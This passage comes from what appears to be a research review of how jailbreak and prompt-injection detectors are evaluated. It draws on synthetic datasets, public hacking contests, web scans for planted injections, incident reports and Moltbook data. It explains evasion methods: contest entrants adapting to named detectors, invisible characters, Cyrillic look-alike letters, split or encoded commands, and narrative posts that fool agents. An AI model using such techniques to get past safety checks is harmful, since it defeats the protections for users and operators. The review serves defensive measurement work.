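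Outsiders can't retrain Qwen3Guard without its data, but they could vary the age and style of the attacks separately. They could test it on old and new forum-style jailbreaks and old and new research-framed requests, all with the same payloads. If leakage is the main cause, recall should be much lower on the new forum-style jailbreaks than on the old ones. If research framing is the main difficulty, recall should be low on those requests whatever their age. Each group would also need harmless prompts in the same style, to check that a classifier isn't reacting to style alone, for example by flagging any prompt that mentions a thesis.

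Existing results suggest that style matters more than exact wording. Piet and colleagues' fixed classifier lost only a few points of recall on later forum jailbreaks, though repeated templates may have helped it. In Liu's test, training on the attack instructions did not improve PIGuard's performance.

### Machine-written attacks built from real tactics

WildJailbreak, a widely used dataset, doesn't fit neatly on either side of a comparison between harvested and lab-constructed attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how its developers made it:

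1. They took prompts from single-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat where OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the answer. They kept about 16,850 prompts that also drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model.
2. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics, such as opening with a content warning. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these tactics and new ones. It found 105,438 instances, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics.
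3. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests. GPT-4 and another model, Mixtral, rewrote them using two to seven randomly chosen tactics each, and filters removed results that had drifted off topic or become harmless.

The training set contains 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts, and the developers made another 2,000 for testing. The tactics come from real users, but machines generated the payloads and the final wording.

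Old collected attacks are still useful mainly for their variety. The real conversations contained about eleven times as many distinct tactics as a set of 666 forum jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, although they also included far more prompts. A researcher inventing disguises would probably miss many of these tactics. The method also lets developers attach any payload to any tactic and make harmless prompts with the same disguises.

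Real users choose tactics that they think will work together, and they copy successful prompts from one another. Random selection also discards these combinations, along with how often and when people use each one. The prompts take on the writing style of the models that produced them, and the developers warn that they "do not fully resemble" real users' queries. The first step leaves out every attack where the moderation tool flagged neither the prompt nor the answer, and these are among the attacks most needed to test a classifier's recall.

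An experiment with chatbots gives a rough idea of how well such data substitutes for real attacks. The developers fine-tuned a model on general instructions, with and without WildJailbreak. Adding the dataset cut the attack success rate from 71.0% to 1.7% on the dataset's own test prompts, and from 66.0% to 14.0% on forum jailbreaks. The training also helped against jailbreaks that people wrote, but a test on WildJailbreak alone would have made the model look much safer than it was. The experiment measured chatbot refusals, so the difference may not be the same size for classifiers.

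### Wrong labels for where attacks came from

Researchers often lose these distinctions when they reuse someone else's dataset. Mixtral and GPT-4 wrote the WildJailbreak prompts, but *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset as more than 2,000 "naturally occurring" prompts from real-world interactions. Its system, which compares prompts with a store of known attacks and summaries of research papers, detected 87.5% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 54.0% for Llama Guard 4 and 49.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. A reader relying on the paper's description would mistake these for results on attacks collected from real use.

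The same study also tests two jailbreak templates from forums, AIM and Developer Mode, and the system detected every attack that used them. But Chang and colleagues credit both templates to Shen and colleagues, whose collection also supplied part of the system's store of known attacks. The system may therefore have only recognised templates it already had.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) trains a classifier on WildGuard's dataset and wrongly calls a test on WildJailbreak "out-of-domain". WildTeaming produced the adversarial prompts in both datasets, so the classifier had already trained on the same kind of machine-written disguise.

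Labels in collections of attacks from real use can be wrong too. Chang and colleagues examined why their system had flagged some harmless prompts, including a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome. The closest match in the store was another travel-planning request, which the forum collection listed as a jailbreak. A second false alarm matched a prompt asking the model to act as a coding tutor. Judging by the excerpts in the study, neither entry is an attack. A classifier that correctly passes such entries will have lower measured recall in any test that uses the collection's labels.

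These labelling errors could also help detect leakage. A classifier is unlikely to flag a travel plan unless it has learned the wrong label for that plan. If it flags the mislabelled entries but passes new travel plans written in the same way, it was probably trained on the collection.

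## Attacks submitted to public contests

People decide which entries in forum collections count as attacks, and they are sometimes wrong. A contest can instead use a fixed rule, such as whether the entrant extracted a password. Contests also attract many people who change their attacks when a defence blocks them, and organisers can get entrants' consent in advance to publish what they write.

Most contests have tested how well language models resist attacks without a separate detector. LLMail-Inject is more useful for testing classifiers because entrants had to get past named detectors. When the organisers replayed the attacks that had worked on the contest's email assistant, the best detector missed 0.6% of them. But in one setting, almost a third of the teams that tried to get past that detector succeeded.

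### Games with a password or a target phrase

In Gandalf, a game that the security company Lakera has run since May 2023, players try to extract a password from a chatbot. Each level has a different defence, and entering the password opens the next level. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) report more than a million players and over 40 million prompts and password guesses.

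The researchers also ran a randomised version of the game for research in late 2024. Its defences included stricter instructions to the chatbot, a filter for words such as "password", and a second language model that checked each prompt and answer. When the researchers resubmitted players' final prompts to each of these defences, only 14.5% failed against all three, so the defences stopped largely different attacks. The last level combined the defences, and between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached it still got the password.

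Lakera's *DEFCON Welcomes Mosscap* describes Mosscap as a spin-off of Gandalf that Lakera developed with the AI Village, a group at the DEF CON hacker conference. Lakera designed it to teach visitors about prompt injection while they took part in a larger contest there, so many of its attacks probably came from beginners. Even so, Fomin's probe missed a fifth of the Mosscap attacks when trained only on other datasets.

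*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes a contest with ten tasks and $37,500 in prizes. Entrants had to make a model output "I have been PWNED" or reveal a hidden key while it was supposed to be translating or writing a story. Some tasks banned certain words from the prompt. The organisers published two collections of prompts. The choice between them matters when testing a classifier, because 7.7% of the 560,161 prompts people tried on the practice page worked, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 they entered for scoring.

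*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which players wrote both attacks and defences. Each player had an imaginary bank account, guarded by a prompt that told a model to say "access granted" only in response to a secret code. Other players stole money by getting the model to say those words. In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a machine learning security conference, teams also wrote filters. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports 44 accepted defences and 35 teams that broke at least one.

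A success rule reliably identifies which messages won, but the outcome doesn't always show whether a message is an attack. A Tensor Trust player could trick the model into revealing the code, then enter it in the next message. The second message wins the money but contains only the code. Toyer and colleagues had to exclude such messages when they assembled a test set. Conversely, most prompts that fail in Gandalf are still attempts to get the password, and a classifier should flag them.

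### Contests against AI agents

Since 2025, the largest contests have targeted agents that can use software tools. The security company Gray Swan ran the Agent Red Teaming Challenge with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and offered $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), entrants got the agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times across 22 models. AI judges made the first decisions, and human experts handled appeals.

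*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest on the same platform. An attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Software checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model scored the answer. Entrants succeeded 8,648 times, and all 13 models failed at least some of the time.

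| Contest | When | Scale | Success condition | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | 2023 | Over 2,800 people, over 600,000 prompts | Model outputs a phrase or hidden key | Instructions, banned words |
| Tensor Trust | From 2023 | Over 563,000 attacks | Model says "access granted" | Other players' prompts |
| SaTML | 2024 | 163 teams, 137,063 chats | Attacker extracts a secret | Other teams' prompts and filters |
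| Gandalf, research version | Oct–Nov 2024 | 15,448 people, 279,675 prompts | Player enters the password | Instructions, word filter, model-based checker |
| LLMail-Inject | Dec 2024–Apr 2025 | 839 people, 461,640 emails | Assistant sends a specified email and no detector objects | Named detectors |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Mar–Apr 2025 | Almost 2,000 people, 1.8 million attempts | Agent breaks a stated rule | Models' own resistance |
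| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Late 2025 | 464 people, 271,588 attempts | Agent takes a harmful action and conceals it | Models' own resistance |

The Tensor Trust figure comes from the conference version of the paper by Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2024). The first version had 126,808 attacks.

Gray Swan repeated the Arena contest five times between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also describes a three-week bug bounty on agents in commercial use. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched its contest platform in October with $300,000 in prizes.

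Outside researchers can use few of these attacks to test classifiers. Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full dataset to two government institutes. They published 95 attacks, all of which had worked on an open model but not on any of the closed ones. A classifier's score on those 95 would be weak evidence of how well it detects the attacks that beat stronger models.

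### How entrants got past the detectors in LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) released every submission to a contest whose target was a simulated email assistant running on Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini. Entrants wrote an email, which the assistant read along with others while carrying out a user's request, such as summarising recent messages. Entrants won if their email avoided being flagged and made the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. In the last of four setups, the message also had to include a profit forecast from another email.

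Three detectors screened the emails, usually one at a time:

- Prompt Shield, a commercial Microsoft classifier, judges the text.
- TaskTracker, a probe, compares a model's activations before and after it reads the emails, to detect whether its task has changed.
- The LLM judge is a language model with instructions to look for prompt injections.

Some levels instead used Spotlighting, which marks the emails so that the assistant can tell them apart from its user's instructions. Others combined all the defences.

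The organisers explained how the defences worked. After each attempt, they told entrants whether the detector had flagged the email and whether the assistant had tried to send the message. Entrants could therefore adapt to each detector, and failed attempts were not penalised.

| Detector | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | Working attacks missed, first phase | Working attacks missed, second phase | False positive rate |
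|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 | 39.6% | 57.5% | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 23.9% | 10.4% | 4.0% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 0.6% | 3.5% | 5.0% |

The first column covers teams that attempted the fourth setup with GPT-4o-mini. The second column averages over all four setups and includes only teams that succeeded. A few very persistent teams raise these averages. To calculate the miss rates, the organisers reran the detectors on every distinct email that had made the assistant use its sending tool, including emails that a detector had originally stopped. The first phase had 25,323 such emails and the second had 3,688.

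The judge's miss rate of 0.6% is compatible with its defeat by a third of the teams because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent chance q of getting past a detector, the chance that at least one of n attempts does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of getting past the judge and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a reworded version of a blocked email will often fail too. But entrants also learned from feedback, which improved their chances. People wrote many of the replayed emails to beat a different detector, so 0.6% probably understates how often the judge would miss attacks designed for it.

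Prompt Shield looks worst partly because its threshold for flagging an email was the strictest. At the thresholds used in the contest, it flagged none of 1,000 ordinary emails from the Enron collection, while TaskTracker flagged 4% and the judge 5%. A lower threshold might have let Prompt Shield catch more attacks while matching the others' false positive rates. Combining all the defences reduced the share of successful teams to 16.6%, but flagging every email that any one detector flagged raised the false positive rate to 10%.

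Getting past a detector often made an attack less effective. In the first phase, the assistant used its sending tool in response to about 19% of the emails that a detector flagged and 4% of those that no detector flagged. The unflagged emails include harmless ones that entrants sent to see how a detector would react, and emails from levels with no detector, so evasion accounts for only part of the difference.

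For the second phase, the organisers blocked the earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them, updated the detectors and gave the assistant stricter instructions. No team beat the combined defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. Because the organisers made these changes together, the results don't show which one helped most.

The replays are easier to interpret because the same versions of Prompt Shield and TaskTracker were run on the emails from both phases. Prompt Shield missed a larger share of the new attacks than of the earlier ones, while TaskTracker missed a smaller share, so the new attacks were harder for some detectors but not in general. Prompt Shield's recall fell by 18 points within a few months. Recall for Piet and colleagues' classifier on forum jailbreaks fell by about five points over nine months, but the people who wrote those jailbreaks were not trying to beat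 it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat all 12 published defences they tested, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### An assistant that kept its secret

A smaller challenge had the opposite result. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes inviting the public to email an AI agent and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. By the time the account appeared in June, more than 2,000 people had sent over 6,000 emails, and none had obtained the secret. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines of instructions that forbade it to reveal the file or act on commands in emails.

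After about 500 emails, the agent noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. It also processed emails in batches at first, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval then changed the setup so that the agent read each email in a fresh context. In an ordinary inbox, where attacks are rare, an agent would have no such warning.

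Senders also got much less feedback for improving their attacks than in LLMail-Inject. Most got none, because replies were too expensive and Irarrázaval had told the agent not to send any. The challenge tested an agent rather than a classifier, so it provides no recall or false positive rate.

### How contest entrants differ from real attackers

Most of these contests set artificial goals, such as getting a model to reveal a password, say a silly phrase or send an email containing the word "confirmation". These outputs are harmless, so contest attacks are better suited to testing prompt injection detectors than classifiers for harmful content. Even for those detectors, real attacks might be easier to detect because of their payload, or harder if the payload looks like an ordinary business request.

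Contest entrants can also fail as often as they like, whereas a real service can suspend an account. Pfister and colleagues estimated the effect of suspensions in Gandalf by simulating a rule that ended a player's session after three flagged prompts. With the three defences combined, the rule stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past each of them. It would also lock out some harmless users whose prompts looked suspicious.

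Prizes and scoring rules influence what people write. HackAPrompt gave higher scores to shorter prompts, and entries got shorter as the deadline approached. Tensor Trust required strong players to follow restrictions, such as using no vowels, when attacking weaker ones. In the Arena contest, entrants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers rarely know this much.

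These differences bias a classifier's score in both directions. Free retries and inside knowledge should make the best contest attacks harder to catch than most real ones. But contests also attract beginners and curious visitors, whose attempts may be easier to catch than those of people with a serious purpose.

Contest data also contains many near-copies. Only 69,906 of the 126,808 attacks in Tensor Trust's first release were distinct, and successful tricks spread because players could study the attacks used against their own accounts. The Arena contest's organisers removed exact duplicates but not reworded ones. One person made 63 successful attacks using almost the same text in 21 scenarios.

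### Near-copies and effective sample size

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, Help Net Security, 20 November 2026) reported that training on more attacks had left AI agents easier to hijack. The underlying study, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, then retrained the model on the attacks that worked. PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282.

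The researchers tested each retrained model on 40 tasks with three unfamiliar types of attack. The most effective type hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks (47.5%) and the other model in 11 (27.5%). The researchers suspect the tools kept reusing a few strategies in different words. They had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, then measured how well the strategies found so far explained an unfamiliar set. The scores for both tools soon stopped improving, though their collections kept growing.

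The evidence that a larger collection can be worse is thin. The larger collection produced the weaker model in three of four comparisons, but apart from the first, the differences were only one or two tasks out of 40. "Weaker" here means easier to hijack than a model trained on fewer attacks, not than an untrained model. The attacks also came from different tools, so size was not the only difference. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a more direct test, in which adding machine-generated attacks based mostly on two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

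Machines wrote the attacks in these experiments, but contest entrants also reuse what works, and repetition affects testing as well as training. If a classifier catches one version of an attack, it will probably catch the next, so the second result adds little information. The effective sample size is the number of independent attacks that would give an equally precise estimate. For n attacks in equal groups of m similar ones, it is

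n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0, every attack counts in full. If ρ is 1, each group counts as a single attack.

The 25,323 working attacks from LLMail-Inject's first phase came from at most 292 teams, or about 87 per team. If the correlation within a team (ρ) is 0.3, the effective sample size is about 950, and the margin of error on Prompt Shield's miss rate grows from 0.6 to about 3 percentage points. The true ρ is unknown, and a few very active teams would reduce the effective sample size further. Even so, the 16-point gap between Prompt Shield and TaskTracker is probably too large to come from sampling error.

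The correction matters more for Irarrázaval's challenge. When none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. Counting the 6,000 emails gives a limit of 0.05%, but one person sent 20 variations within four minutes, and those are hardly independent attempts. Counting the 2,000 senders instead gives 0.15%. Neither limit accounts for the agent's suspicion that it was in an exercise.

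Near-copies can also change recall, because a popular attack counts many times. Counting every copy is appropriate if the aim is to predict how much traffic a classifier will catch and real attackers copy one another as much as contest entrants do. But the number of copies in a contest depends on the scoring rules and on how persistent a few entrants were. Reporting recall both over all attacks and with each group of near-copies weighted equally would show how much the result depends on repetition.

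HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* describes contest data as over-represented in the datasets developers use for training. Copies cause a further problem here because, as with ToxicChat, a random split can put copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting their data by team and phase instead, and they published anonymous team numbers and timestamps to allow this.

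## Attacks found on web pages and in incident reports

Unlike entrants in LLMail-Inject, who knew which detector they had to beat, people who plant prompt injections on web pages usually don't know which AI systems will read them or whether those systems use a detector. Researchers have collected thousands of these injections by searching archived pages. Most are pranks, protests or attempts to make an AI system produce nonsense, and few researchers have tested detectors on them. Most scans search for well-known phrases, so the injections they find are probably easier to detect than the ones they miss. Incident reports describe some attacks that are more serious, but they seldom include everything needed to test a detector.

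### How the scans worked

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web pages from 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They gathered phrases typical of prompt injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, from research papers and industry reports, then varied the wording until they had 3,963 phrases. The search found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers sorted these in groups of similar matches and kept the ones that worked as instructions to an AI system, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 of every million pages searched.

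The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, bringing the total to 15,387. These were targeted searches, so they add examples but don't help estimate how common injections are.

About half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends before a page and browsers don't display. The researchers accepted every match in a header without reviewing it, because the matched phrases are very unlikely to appear there by accident. Outside the headers, only about 30% of the Common Crawl matches passed review. The rest included tutorials, code examples and articles about prompt injection.

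Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of several Common Crawl snapshots, each with two to three billion pages. The team also started with popular phrases and found that most matches were harmless. They had Gemini, Google's language model, judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, then checked the results themselves. They reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but published no totals.

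Security companies have also searched data from their own products. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, describes injections that Palo Alto Networks researchers found this way, and gives percentages but not the number of cases. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten verified cases found by searching for only four English phrases.

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports a scan in which the security company Signals Corps checked only the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. Of the 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems, 7,271 directed those systems to another resource, such as a file describing the site. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts. The company later scanned the llms.txt files that 113,457 sites provide for AI systems and found two injection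 attempts.

| Scan | Material | Injections found | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion pages, plus two server search engines | 15,387 on 2,042 hosts | Disrupting AI systems (58%), protecting data (27%), identifying bots (20%) |
| Google | Snapshots of 2–3 billion pages | Not published | Pranks, guiding AI summaries, promoting businesses, deterring AI agents |
| Unit 42 | Data from security products | Not published | Irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%), getting past content moderation (9.5%) |
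| Forcepoint | Data from security products | 10 | Fraud, data destruction, theft of access keys, denial of service |
| Andrews | Headers of 217 million responses | 30 sites | Pranks (22 sites) |

Khodayari and colleagues allowed an injection to have more than one aim, so their percentages overlap.

### Pranks, notices and attacks

Attempts to steal data were rare. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 injections that asked for secrets or for a system's hidden instructions, and 157 that contained commands, such as one to delete a database. Google's team also found some destructive commands, but thought they were unlikely to work. The team saw little sign that attackers were using the more advanced data-theft techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

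Unit 42 found a larger share of serious attacks, perhaps because security products encounter more malicious sites than a general archive contains. It also found 37.8% of its injections in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 236 visible ones (1.5%), partly because their collection includes many header injections, which visitors can't see. A detector that uses hidden text as a warning sign would therefore do much better on their collection than on Unit 42's.

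Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which its researchers took as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found much more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections they found. One template, which tells the AI system to repeat a fixed text forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts. Site owners copying one another could also produce this repetition.

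The repetition makes recall on this collection very sensitive to a few templates. The most common one, a request for random numbers, accounts for 3,504 injections. Missing it would lower a detector's recall by 23 points, compared with 0.3 points if each of the 363 templates counted equally.

The collection also includes text that many operators would not call an attack. More than 4,000 of the injections are meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted material. About 3,100 are meant to identify bots, for example by telling any AI system that fills in a form to include a particular word. A company whose agent fills in forms might want to block the bot test, but a detector that does not flag a copyright notice has not necessarily failed, so counting every such notice as a miss would understate recall.

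Leakage could have the opposite effect. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time. Developers often train language models on Common Crawl, so a detector built on one of these models may be tested on text that was in the model's training data.

### How the search rule can inflate recall

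Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their injections directly order the model to change its task. They found these injections by searching for specific phrases, many of which are orders of this kind, so the figure partly reflects the choice of phrases. They describe their count as a lower bound because the search misses disguised text, unfamiliar wording, instructions in images and text in most languages other than English. It also misses sites that show an injection only to AI agents and send ordinary crawlers a harmless page.

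If the search can find a share k of all injections, a detector's overall recall is

R = k·R_found + (1 − k)·R_missed,

where R_found is its recall on injections the search finds and R_missed its recall on the rest. Suppose that the search finds 40% of injections, and the detector catches 95% of those but only half of the others. Its overall recall is 68%, though a test on the collected injections would give 95%. Nobody knows the real value of k. In the extreme case, a detector that consisted of the same list of phrases would have perfect recall on the collection however many other injections it missed.

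Google's use of Gemini adds another filter, because any injection that Gemini classified as ordinary page content may have been excluded before people reviewed the results. A detector built on Gemini or a similar model would probably miss the same injections, but a test on the final collection would not reveal those misses.

Attackers disguise text to avoid phrase searches. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Some put invisible characters between letters, replaced Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, or split a command across several parts of the page. Others were encoded, and the page decoded them only after it loaded, so a search of the source code would not find the command. The page also contained plainer versions of the prompt, which a phrase search might have found, but such a search could easily miss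 a page with only the disguised versions.

Other injections need no disguise because they don't sound like commands. The Decoder reported that the security company Zenity ran an experiment on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Zenity posted links to a site it controlled, and more than 1,000 agent endpoints visited the site within a week. In its tests, posts that told a story worked, while crude prompt injections did not. Researchers wrote these posts, so they are not attacks collected from real use. The results still suggest that phrase searches may find mainly the attacks that agents already ignore.

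Checking random pages by hand would avoid the bias, but at the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, a reviewer would have to read about 124,000 pages to find one with an injection. Searching for hidden text would be more practical and would find hidden injections whatever their wording. It would miss visible injections, which made up more than a third of Unit 42's cases, and would also pick up a lot of harmless hidden text, such as menus that open when clicked.

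### Detectors tested on injections from live sites

The scans were mostly meant to count and describe injections, not to measure recall. Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 language models on 100 different injections, each in four formats, by asking for a summary of the page. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%) and pointed it out in 838 (16.1%). In six runs, a model recognised the injection but still followed it. Small models pointed out the injection in 4.8% of runs and closed commercial models in 25.1%. These rates do not measure a detector's recall, because the models were not asked to look for injections.

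Models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received its code, and 0.2% when they received the full response with its headers. Converting a page to plain text normally removes headers and comments, so some of the 100 injections may never have reached the models in that format, and the rate for those that did could be higher than 3.9%. The rates for the longer formats are lower partly because some models ran out of room and produced no usable answer. A detector's recall could also depend on the format, and missing an injection in a header does no harm if the agent never receives the header.

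*BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of pages for testing injection detectors. Each pair has an attack page and a harmless control page, and 32,187 of the pairs use injections found on live websites. The pairing makes it harder for a detector to score well just by recognising the kind of page that tends to carry attacks. The researchers tested 16 language models as detectors on three text formats. The highest-scoring model still wrongly flagged 13.82% to 15.10% of the harmless pages.

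If attacks were as rare as in Khodayari and colleagues' scan, a detector with that false positive rate would raise about 17,000 false alarms for every real injection. The true ratio could be lower, because the scan missed some injections and an agent may visit riskier pages than the average page in Common Crawl. But even after any realistic correction, the detector would raise too many false alarms to be suitable for blocking pages automatically.

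The same study found that harvested injections can be developed into much stronger attacks. An automated attacker revised benchmark injections that had failed, using feedback from the target agent. The revised versions succeeded 78.79% of the time on average. The low success rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured is therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve, though the two studies used different tasks and models. Some models in *BrowseSafe++* also recognised injections when asked to detect them but followed the same injections while carrying out a task.

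A detector's recall on the 32,187 harvested pairs would mean little without a comparison, because recall varies so much between lab-constructed sets. The other 6,488 pairs in *BrowseSafe++* could serve as the comparison if they are lab-constructed and otherwise similar to the harvested pairs in page type, aim and language.

### What incident reports publish

To test a classifier on an incident, a researcher needs the exact text of the attack, the material around it, and harmless examples from the same service. If the attack targeted an agent, the researcher also needs the user's request. Andrews describes tests in which Claude models ignored instructions in headers by default, but followed them in seven of nine runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions. A detector given only the header could not have determined whether the user wanted the agent to follow it.

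Unit 42 first reported the scam advertisement in December 2025. Its account is unusually detailed, covering the website's name, the seller's aim and the disguises used. The seller advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and fake customer comments, and wanted an AI reviewer to approve the page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad-checking system in use.

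Even this account is not enough for a test. It shows parts of the page's code as pictures, and someone who typed out the text from a picture would lose the invisible characters and could easily replace the Cyrillic letters with Latin ones, making the attack easier to detect. A researcher could instead download the page from the published address, if it is still there. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited their pages in January 2026, about three months after the snapshot, 34% of the injections in HTML elements were gone. The test would also need the AI reviewer's instructions and a supply of honest advertisements, neither of which Unit 42 could be expected to have.

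Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites hiding text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Ordinary checkout pages would be the right harmless examples for testing a detector of this attack, because they also tell visitors to pay. If the test used news articles instead, a detector could score perfectly and still block many legitimate online shops.

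Incident databases provide less material for testing. *Moltbook AI Social Network Hit by Major Security Breach and Scams* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. According to its AI-generated summary, a breach exposed access keys, private messages and user data from more than 25,000 accounts. The summary mentions prompt injection only as something experts had warned about, so a researcher who searched the database for prompt injections could find this entry and still have no attack to test.

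Reports on AI systems also cover attacks that a misuse classifier is not meant to catch. Fortune (2026) described 14 fake "skills", or add-ons for AI agents, on a site called ClawHub. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools but contained malware. One tricked people into pasting a command that downloaded harmful scripts. A malware scanner is the natural defence against these add-ons, and a prompt injection detector that let them through might have been working as designed.

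### Which attacks become incidents

An attack appears in an incident report only if someone notices it, understands what happened and decides to disclose it. Companies may have legal reasons to withhold the attack's text. This selection can raise or lower measured recall, depending on how the attacks were discovered.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 attacks and its classifier flags 700. Analysts write reports on 10% of the flagged attacks, or 70. Of the 300 missed attacks, 1% cause enough trouble to be investigated, which adds three more reports. The classifier caught 70 of the 73 reported attacks, or 96%, although its true recall is 70%. Another company's classifier would probably also score too high on these reports if it detects similar attacks.

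A database that records only attacks that did damage would understate a classifier's recall. If the classifier blocks every attack it flags, those attacks do no damage and are never recorded. Its measured recall would then be close to zero even if it had stopped nearly every attack. Developers can still use the recorded incidents to find weaknesses, but not to estimate how common those weaknesses are.

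A honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract attackers, avoids some of this selection because it records everything that arrives. In one experiment summarized on daily.dev, a researcher planted prompt injections in the pages of a decoy website to expose AI agents that were trying to break in. Within hours, one visitor made 58 requests in 19 minutes, switched between software tools and picked up fake passwords hidden in the page's code. The researcher inferred from this behaviour that the visitor was an AI agent.

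The log records the actions of an attacking agent rather than attacks on one, so it is of little use for testing a prompt injection detector. The injections in the experiment came from the researcher, who used them as a defence. Web scans can pick up the same kind of trap, and Khodayari and colleagues classified 598 of the injections they found as honeypots. To collect prompt injections, a decoy would have to pose as a chatbot or an AI agent and attract people who wanted to manipulate it.

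### The Moltbook datasets

Moltbook launched in January 2026 as a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, usually under human supervision. Its posts are public, and an agent that reads them may encounter injections from other agents. Keane (2026) published two collections from the site in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, labelling posts and comments as injections if they contained certain keywords. The larger collection had 137,014 items, and 10.07% were labelled as injections. Keane reports a rate of 18.85% for the smaller one, but the paper's counts of 4,209 injections in 47,735 items give 8.8%.

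Most of these injections were probably not real. Keane later found that the software had been matching parts of words. It searched for DAN, the jailbreak character, and found the name in "redundant", "dance" and "dangerous". *The Substring Trap*, a web page on the error, reports that requiring whole words reduced the rate in a collection of 207,391 items from 9.87% to 1.48%. Only 0.083%, or about 170 items, matched phrases that strongly suggest an attack. (That fall in the rate implies about 17,400 false positives, but the page gives 10,176, so the list may be incomplete or the two rates may have different bases.)

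The error also undermines a finding about the types of attack. Keane concluded that 65.2% of the injections in the smaller collection tried to give an agent a new identity, the category that included DAN. Keane checked the method against a manual review of 500 items. If that sample was random, it should have contained around 50 flagged items, enough to make the problem obvious.

Testing a classifier against the original labels would have given a badly misleading result. At most about 15% of the flagged items contained a whole keyword, so if none of the others were attacks, a perfect classifier would have had a recall of about 15% or less. The corrected labels are better, but they still don't distinguish an agent that quotes an injection from one that is attempting it. They also mark any attack without a keyword as harmless, a weakness they share with the web scans.

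Repetition is also a problem here. One account posted 27% of the supposed injections in Keane's smaller collection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites research that found one malicious actor was responsible for most of the prompt injection observed on Moltbook. A classifier's recall on such data could depend largely on whether it recognised one account's habits.

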